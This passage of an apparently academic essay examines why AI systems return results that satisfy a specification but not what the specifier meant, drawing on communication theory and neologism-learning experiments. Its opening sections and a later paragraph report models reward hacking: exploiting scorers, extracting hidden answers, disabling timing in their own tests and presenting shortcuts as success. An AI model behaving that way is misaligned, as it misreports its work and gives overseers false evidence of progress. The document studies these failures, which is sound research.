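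All the leading models they tested exploited the scoring in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. The researchers also compared four open models with versions given further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The further training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. It probably did not make the models worse at understanding requests. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Unlike in METR's result with o3, telling models not to exploit the task reduced the rate substantially, though it did not eliminate it.

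More recent models still behave this way. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. METR does not report asking whether the model thought its users would approve.

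An agent can also recognise a shortcut without recognising that the user would object to it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that ended in reward hacking. In 291 runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. It explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in only 113 (17%). Some of the 291 may be real misunderstandings. METR likewise found tasks on which o3 consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers stronger evidence of awareness, with reasoning traces in which models acknowledge the rules of a game and dismiss legitimate moves before breaking the rules.

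How researchers ask can also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 language models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in specific dilemmas. When the models had to choose one of two values in the abstract, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So when a model says it would never cheat and then cheats, that is weak evidence that it understood the user and ignored them. o3's answer to METR's question about a specific plan is better evidence, because o3 was judging the plan it had proposed.

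At least some of o3's errors therefore did not come from a missing concept. o3 could apply the user's idea of what counts as completing the task when someone asked, but it acted on a different idea. A defender of the view about residual features could reply that this different idea was o3's own, but the user would have understood "get the highest score" too.

### A classification by source

These cases and the omitted attributes discussed earlier suggest five sources of error. Let E_H(t) be the set of outcomes to which the specifier applies a term t, and E_M(t) the set to which the machine applies it. Suppose the machine returns an outcome o that the specifier rejects.

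| Source of the error | How to recognise it | Example with coatings | Example from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared term | o is outside E_H(t) but inside E_M(t), and other machines differ | One supplier's models take "non-porous" to mean "containing little empty space" | Two judges disagree about whether a curriculum is "factual" |
| Term shared only by machines | o is outside E_H(t) but inside E_M(t), and most other machines agree with this one | All available models take "non-porous" to mean "containing little empty space" | Four models give the same answer about a script, against the reference |
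| Missing term | o is inside E_H(t) for every term in the request | The film is hard and watertight but peels off | Several refusals all comply with the rules, but only some suggest a safe alternative |
| Contradictory terms | No outcome is inside E_H(t) for every term | Nothing may pass through the film, but hydrogen must escape | Assuming good intentions conflicts with withholding dangerous information |
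| Understood but not followed | o is outside both E_H(t) and E_M(t) for some term | The network detects the channels, but the search ignores them | o3 returns the scorer's own answer |

If the machine has some version of every term in the request, an error must take one of four forms. The first is that no outcome satisfies the whole request as the specifier means it. If some outcomes do, o may be one of them, and the specifier forgot to mention something. Otherwise, o breaks one of her terms, and the machine either fails to detect this or detects it and returns o anyway.

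The final row stretches the definition of a specification error, which requires the outcome to satisfy the task's terms as the machine applies them. The program o3 wrote satisfied the scoring function but not the task as o3 itself described it. The case belongs in the table because, as in the other cases, the person who set the task sees a result that looks like success but is not what she wanted.

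Only the errors in the first two rows require the machine to apply a term differently from the specifier. The other three can occur even when the two share every concept. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes, for instance, applies even if the engineer and the machine both have the concept of adhesion. Residual features are therefore one of several sources of specification errors. None of the studies above sorted a single set of failures into all five groups, so the groups' relative frequency is unknown, and it probably varies between systems. A coating-design system with no model of people, for example, cannot understand what the engineer wanted and disregard it, but its search can fail to use something its network detects.

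The engineer can also explain the same failure in two ways. If she asks for a "safe" film and receives a toxic one because the machine takes "safe" to mean "not flammable", she could attribute the error to an unshared term or to a missing one. Either way, she would add a requirement about toxicity.

When a film leaks, the order of her checks matters more than the label. She can first ask whether any film could meet all her requirements, and then whether this one meets them as she understands them. If it fails only on "non-porous", she should find out how the machine classified it. If the machine classified it as non-porous, she can check whether models from other families do the same, though they could all be wrong. If the machine classified it as porous and returned it anyway, a better definition of "non-porous" will not help.

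## Repairing a partly shared vocabulary

If the machine classified the leaking film as non-porous, the engineer has to get her meaning across another way. She could give more detail, teach the machine a new word, test what it returns and try again, or compare how several machines interpret her request. Each repair relies on something she and the machine already share.

### Saying more

Most expressions have several possible meanings, and a listener chooses the one the speaker most probably intends. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, model what happens when the two sides judge these probabilities differently. Let p(m) be the speaker's probability for a meaning m before she has said anything, and q(m) the listener's. These distributions are their priors, and they are α-close if

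p(m) ≤ α q(m) and q(m) ≤ α p(m) for every m

so α is 1 when the priors are identical and grows with the mismatch.

The two sides also share a dictionary, which lists the meanings that each expression could have. The listener picks the listed meaning that is most probable under q. The speaker knows α but not q, so she uses the shortest expression for which her meaning is more than α² times as probable, under p, as any other listed meaning m′. The listener then picks the right one, because

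q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α p(m′) ≥ q(m′)

Suppose the dictionary gives "non-porous" three meanings, and the engineer's probabilities are 0.80 for "lets no liquid water through", 0.15 for "contains little empty space" and 0.05 for "lets no gas through". The first meaning, which she intends, is 5.3 times as probable as the second. If α is 2, she needs a ratio above 4, so the word alone is enough. If α is 3, she needs a ratio above 9, so she would have to use a longer expression, such as "non-porous to liquid water". A machine with probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, for example, is within a factor of 3 of her on every meaning, but it would interpret the word alone as "contains little empty space".

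To work out how much longer, Juba and colleagues use a dictionary that gives every meaning a random code of each length. Fewer than α²/p(m) other meanings are probable enough to compete with m, and each shares its code of i bits with probability 2⁻ⁱ. About log₂(α²/p(m)) bits, plus at most 2, are therefore enough on average to exclude them all. Averaging over meanings gives

expected length ≤ H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2

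where the entropy H(p) = Σ p(m) log₂(1/p(m)) is roughly the length needed when the priors are identical.

*The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) shows that the 2 log₂ α term is almost unavoidable if the listener must never misunderstand. If the listener may misunderstand a fraction ε of messages, H(p) + log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits are enough.

Suppose there are a million possible tasks, but the engineer usually wants one of a few dozen, so the entropy of the choice is 6 bits. If each task had its own number, each number would take about 20 bits.

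| Largest factor by which the priors differ (α) | Bits needed with no misunderstandings | Bits needed if 5% may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 20 | 17.3 |
| 256 | 24 | 19.3 |

Message length grows slowly with the mismatch. Raising α from 4 to 64 adds 8 bits if the engineer allows no errors and 4 if she allows some. But at 64 the error-free scheme takes as many bits as numbering every task, so she gains nothing from the machine's knowledge of what people usually ask for. The 5% error rate is also an average over tasks, so a task she sets once in a hundred times could fail every time. Juba and colleagues acknowledge that some misreadings matter more than others, and give the example of a job reference with the line "you would be lucky to get him to work for you".

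Braverman and Juba note that if the listener can reply and tell the speaker when to stop, the overhead is roughly the relative entropy between the priors, which is at most log₂ α. Without replies, the overhead is larger because the message must work for every listener the speaker might have.

Haramaty and Sudan (2018), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, illustrate this with two people who rank the same N films and whose ranks for any film differ by at most two places. Alice wants to tell Bob her favourite. Bob knows that it is among his top three, but Alice knows only that his top three are among her top five. If they share a random dictionary, she needs a fixed number of bits, regardless of N. Haramaty and Sudan could not establish whether a fixed number is also enough without the dictionary. Their general scheme without a random dictionary needs a constant multiple of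 H(p) + log₂ α + log₂ log₂ N bits.

They also question whether a real dictionary could be independent of its users' beliefs, as the scheme's random dictionary is. The engineer faces a serious difficulty here, because the scheme assumes that both sides agree on what each expression could mean and disagree only about how likely each meaning is. If the machine has no concept of a continuous channel, then q(m) = 0 for her meaning, no value of α is large enough, and no message in the scheme can convey it. Longer messages help when the machine has the right concept but assigns a low probability to her asking for it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that written definitions carry over between language models, since those models all learned from human text.

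### Slightly different criteria

Two parties can also hold slightly different versions of the same criterion. In *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2018), Alice has an input x, and Bob has an input y and wants to compute g(x, y). Alice has to decide what to tell Bob about x, but she knows only a function f that differs from g on at most a fraction δ of inputs.

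This fits the machine reporting to the engineer better than the engineer instructing the machine, because the receiver's version of the criterion counts as correct. Suppose the machine knows the structure of a film (x), the engineer knows the conditions in her pump (y), and she wants to judge by her own criterion whether the film will protect the pump. If both knew her criterion, one k-bit message would let her judge correctly in all but a fraction ε of cases. Ghazi and colleagues prove that if the machine's version of the criterion differs from hers in a fraction δ of cases, a message of order k(1 + I) bits is enough, where I is the mutual information between x and y. Her error rate can then rise to ε + 2δ + θ, where θ is a margin she chooses, and a smaller margin requires a longer message. If the two versions differ in 2% of cases, the mismatch therefore adds at most 4 percentage points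 plus the margin.

If films and pumps vary independently, I is zero and the message grows only by a constant factor. If the inputs are closely related, much more communication can be needed. Ghazi and colleagues construct a case in which Alice and Bob hold related strings of n bits and the functions are parities, which depend on whether a certain count is odd or even. One bit is enough when both know the function. When Alice's version is slightly wrong, they need a number of bits that grows at least as fast as √n to do noticeably better than guessing, even if they can talk back and forth.

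When the engineer gives the instruction and the machine makes the judgement, her version is the correct one. The two versions differ on at most δ of cases, so the error limit rises by another δ. All these limits apply on average over ordinary inputs, not over the unusual films that a search tends to select.

Ghazi and colleagues prove that having both sides agree on one function beforehand can take far more communication than sending x in full. The engineer may therefore do better to ask for a detailed description of the film in front of her than to settle every borderline case of "non-porous" in advance.

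### Teaching the machine a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words because they divide the world up differently. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that seem to match probably differ in detail. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. A new word for a machine concept can be short, and people can combine it with the words they already have. It also discourages them from assuming that the concept is the same as the human one. For example, Hewitt and colleagues would label a network feature that tracks the sentiment of a text "sentiment_M", because it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

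They consider the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts without help. They reply that models will probably keep responding to tiny input changes that people cannot make sense of, and that machines that surpass people will have concepts people lack. The first point is a prediction, and the second is more persuasive for a materials model, which may well predict hardness from patterns no engineer has noticed.

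Another objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe anything new at length. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may always be possible, but compare relying on one to talking about houses without the word "house". Their claim is therefore weaker than their title suggests. A new word saves effort and is easier to combine with others, but existing words might still be able to express the concept.

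The researchers add one word to a language model. They give it its own embedding, use the word in ordinary requests, and adjust only that embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want. Everything else stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In an early test, Google's Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

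Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each of seven concepts, they had a stronger model answer 700 questions three times each, showing the concept in every answer. They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to every question. Training made these answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely. They then asked 100 new questions and measured how far the word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

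The researchers also asked Gemma what each new word meant. In one version, Gemma listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve open questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, turned the answers into a written instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with each synonym or instruction and measured the effect in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

| Concept | New word | Written instruction | Best synonym |
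|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The single-sentence word, for example, cut Gemma's answers from an average of 43 sentences to about two. When words trained in only one phrasing were used in others, the average score for five of the concepts fell from 101% to 75%. Training on ten phrasings and six negated ones raised it to 96%.

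The researchers produced the training answers for these seven concepts with plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so the concepts do not show that people needed new words. A harder test used a concept with no everyday name: answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better than a new word (92% compared with 74%).

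Larger models may not need the training. When the researchers defined five of the original words through ten examples in the prompt, Gemma averaged 46%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 96%.

In either case, the specifier needs examples that show the distinction she cares about. The engineer would have to include some dense films with fine channels, because familiar films fit both readings of "non-porous". The coating designer also has no wording to extend. The closest equivalent to adding words would be a probe for channels, which would have to be trained on the same examples.

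### The word "lack"

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". The response also gave a pronunciation and described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". This explanation was false, since the researchers had made the word up.

They still tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, and Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new embedding, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

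The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks unrelated to people but has the same effect on models as the word it stands for. Odd phrasing alone does not explain the effect, because a "record" answer was as long as usual, at 42.8 sentences. But the researchers did not test how people interpret a request for a "lack answer", and some might guess that something should be missing. Gemma and Gemini come from the same developer, so the result does not show that other companies' models would react the same way.

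A model's account of a word can therefore be false and still contain something that works. A sensible-sounding synonym can also fail. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for its long-answer word, but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter (733 words on average instead of 778).

A high plug-in score does not guarantee a correct definition either. The training examples for "wrong answer" were factually wrong or badly flawed, but the instruction Gemini wrote from Gemma's self-description told the model to reply with random words or characters, or to refuse to engage. That instruction scored 127%, presumably because the judge counted gibberish as very wrong, but it would be useless to someone who wanted plausible wrong answers for a quiz.

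If a machine defines "non-porous" as "having no path for liquid", the engineer should therefore check the definition in two ways. She can replace the word with the definition and see whether the machine still accepts the same films. She also has to judge some of those films herself, because the first check compares the machine only with itself. "Lack" would do fairly well on the first check but, if the researchers are right about how people read it, would fail the second.

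### Trying and checking

Someone who can tell whether a task has succeeded may not need to settle what her words mean first. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) proposed that parties with no common language can communicate if their goals are compatible and they can verify success. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) developed this into a general theory in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*.

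In their model, a user wants something from a server whose language she doesn't know. For example, a computer might need to print a page without knowing the printer's format. The referee, a mathematical device separate from the user and the server, defines the goal and determines whether it has been reached. The user may not be able to observe everything the referee's verdict depends on, so she needs sensing, the ability to predict the verdict from what she can observe. The server must also be helpful, meaning that some user could reach the goal with it.

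Goldreich and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one strategy eventually succeeds with every helpful server. The user lists all the ways of talking to the server, tries the first, and moves to the next whenever sensing shows that she is not making progress. They also prove that, for a one-time task, no strategy can work with every helpful server unless the user has sensing. For an endless series of tasks, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary, and the user still counts as successful if she has a limited number of early failures.

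The strategy can be extremely slow. If 20 bits are needed to specify the right interpretation, there are about a million to try, and Goldreich and colleagues show that in general no method is much better than going through the list. They present the strategy as proof of what is possible and advise against using it as it stands. For cases where the two sides differ only in their priors, Juba and colleagues suggest a faster combination that starts with a short message assuming a small α, checks the result, and assumes a larger α if the check fails.

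Tasks differ greatly in how well they meet the condition, as these examples show.

| Task | How the user learns of a failure | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Printing a page in an unknown format | She looks at the page | A sheet of paper |
| Getting a forecast from an unfamiliar weather service | It rains, although a forecast she understood correctly can also be wrong | Getting wet |
| Finding a film that survives a week under water | She runs water over a sample | One sample |
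| Finding a film that lasts ten years | The pump rusts | The pump |

The method suits the first and third tasks well. It suits the second only over many days, because a single wet afternoon doesn't show whether she misread the forecast. It hardly suits the last, since she would learn of each misunderstanding years too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the objective over time has the same limit.

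Goldreich and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the damage. One is to reset the server, so that a failed attempt does not affect later ones. The other is exploration, or trying a strategy on small cases to see whether it works. The engineer could coat a steel washer before she coats a pump, or test samples at high pressure to make slow leaks appear sooner. A pressure test helps only if films that survive it also last for years, which she would have to establish separately.

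The more interpretations she tries against an imperfect test, the more likely she is to accept a wrong one. Suppose the test passes 5% of bad films, and she would try 20 wrong interpretations before reaching the right one. The chance that the test rejects all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she will probably stop at a wrong interpretation. Kumar and Garrabrant warned of the same problem when developers keep rejecting designs until one passes.

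The machine also has to be unable to tamper with the check. In METR's testing, o3 disabled part of the timing in its own test, so a user who relied on that timing would have seen progress that did not exist. A machine that designs films and only returns descriptions of them cannot interfere with a test that runs water over a sample.

### Comparing interpreters

The engineer can look for unclear terms before she makes anything. She gives several machines the same request, has each apply "non-porous" to the same films, and examines the films on which they disagree. These often show what her wording left open. If one machine rejects the dense film with fine channels and another accepts it, she learns that her request has to mention channels. Zhang and colleagues searched for gaps in OpenAI's Model Spec in much the same way.

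This needs no theory of what any machine means, and it directs her attention to borderline cases she might not have thought of. But somebody still has to decide which machine is right, and some disagreements come from a machine's mistake rather than from the wording.

The greater problem is again a mistake that all the machines share. The table shows what happens if the engineer reviews every film on which the machines disagree, when each machine is wrong on 10% of films, as in the earlier example. It compares the case where all their mistakes are independent with the case where every machine gets the same 3% of films wrong and only the other mistakes are independent.

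| Machines | Films they all misjudge for a shared reason | Films she has to review | Errors that she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10 | None | 65% | Almost none |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 3% | 51% | 3.0% |

If the machines make independent mistakes, three machines are enough to expose nearly all the mistakes. If the machines share some mistakes, as language models often do even when different developers built them, using ten machines instead of three more than doubles the work and finds almost none of the errors that three missed.

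"Lack" shows how this could happen with a term. Someone who compared only Gemma and Gemini would see that both gave shorter answers and might conclude that the word was clear. A person reading the same request would probably have asked what the word meant.

Besides comparing machines, the engineer can compare different wordings of a request. She might ask one machine for films "with no continuous path wide enough for a water molecule" and then for films "that pass a standard leak test". If she expects both requests to cover the same films but the machine returns different sets, it interprets at least one request differently than she does. This check works even if she has only one machine, but like comparing machines, it can miss a shared error, because the machine could misread both requests in the same way.

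She should therefore also test some films on which the machines agree. If three machines share a 3% error, they misjudge about 4% of those films. If she ran a reliable leak test on 100 randomly chosen films from this group, she would expect to find about four mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be only about 2%.
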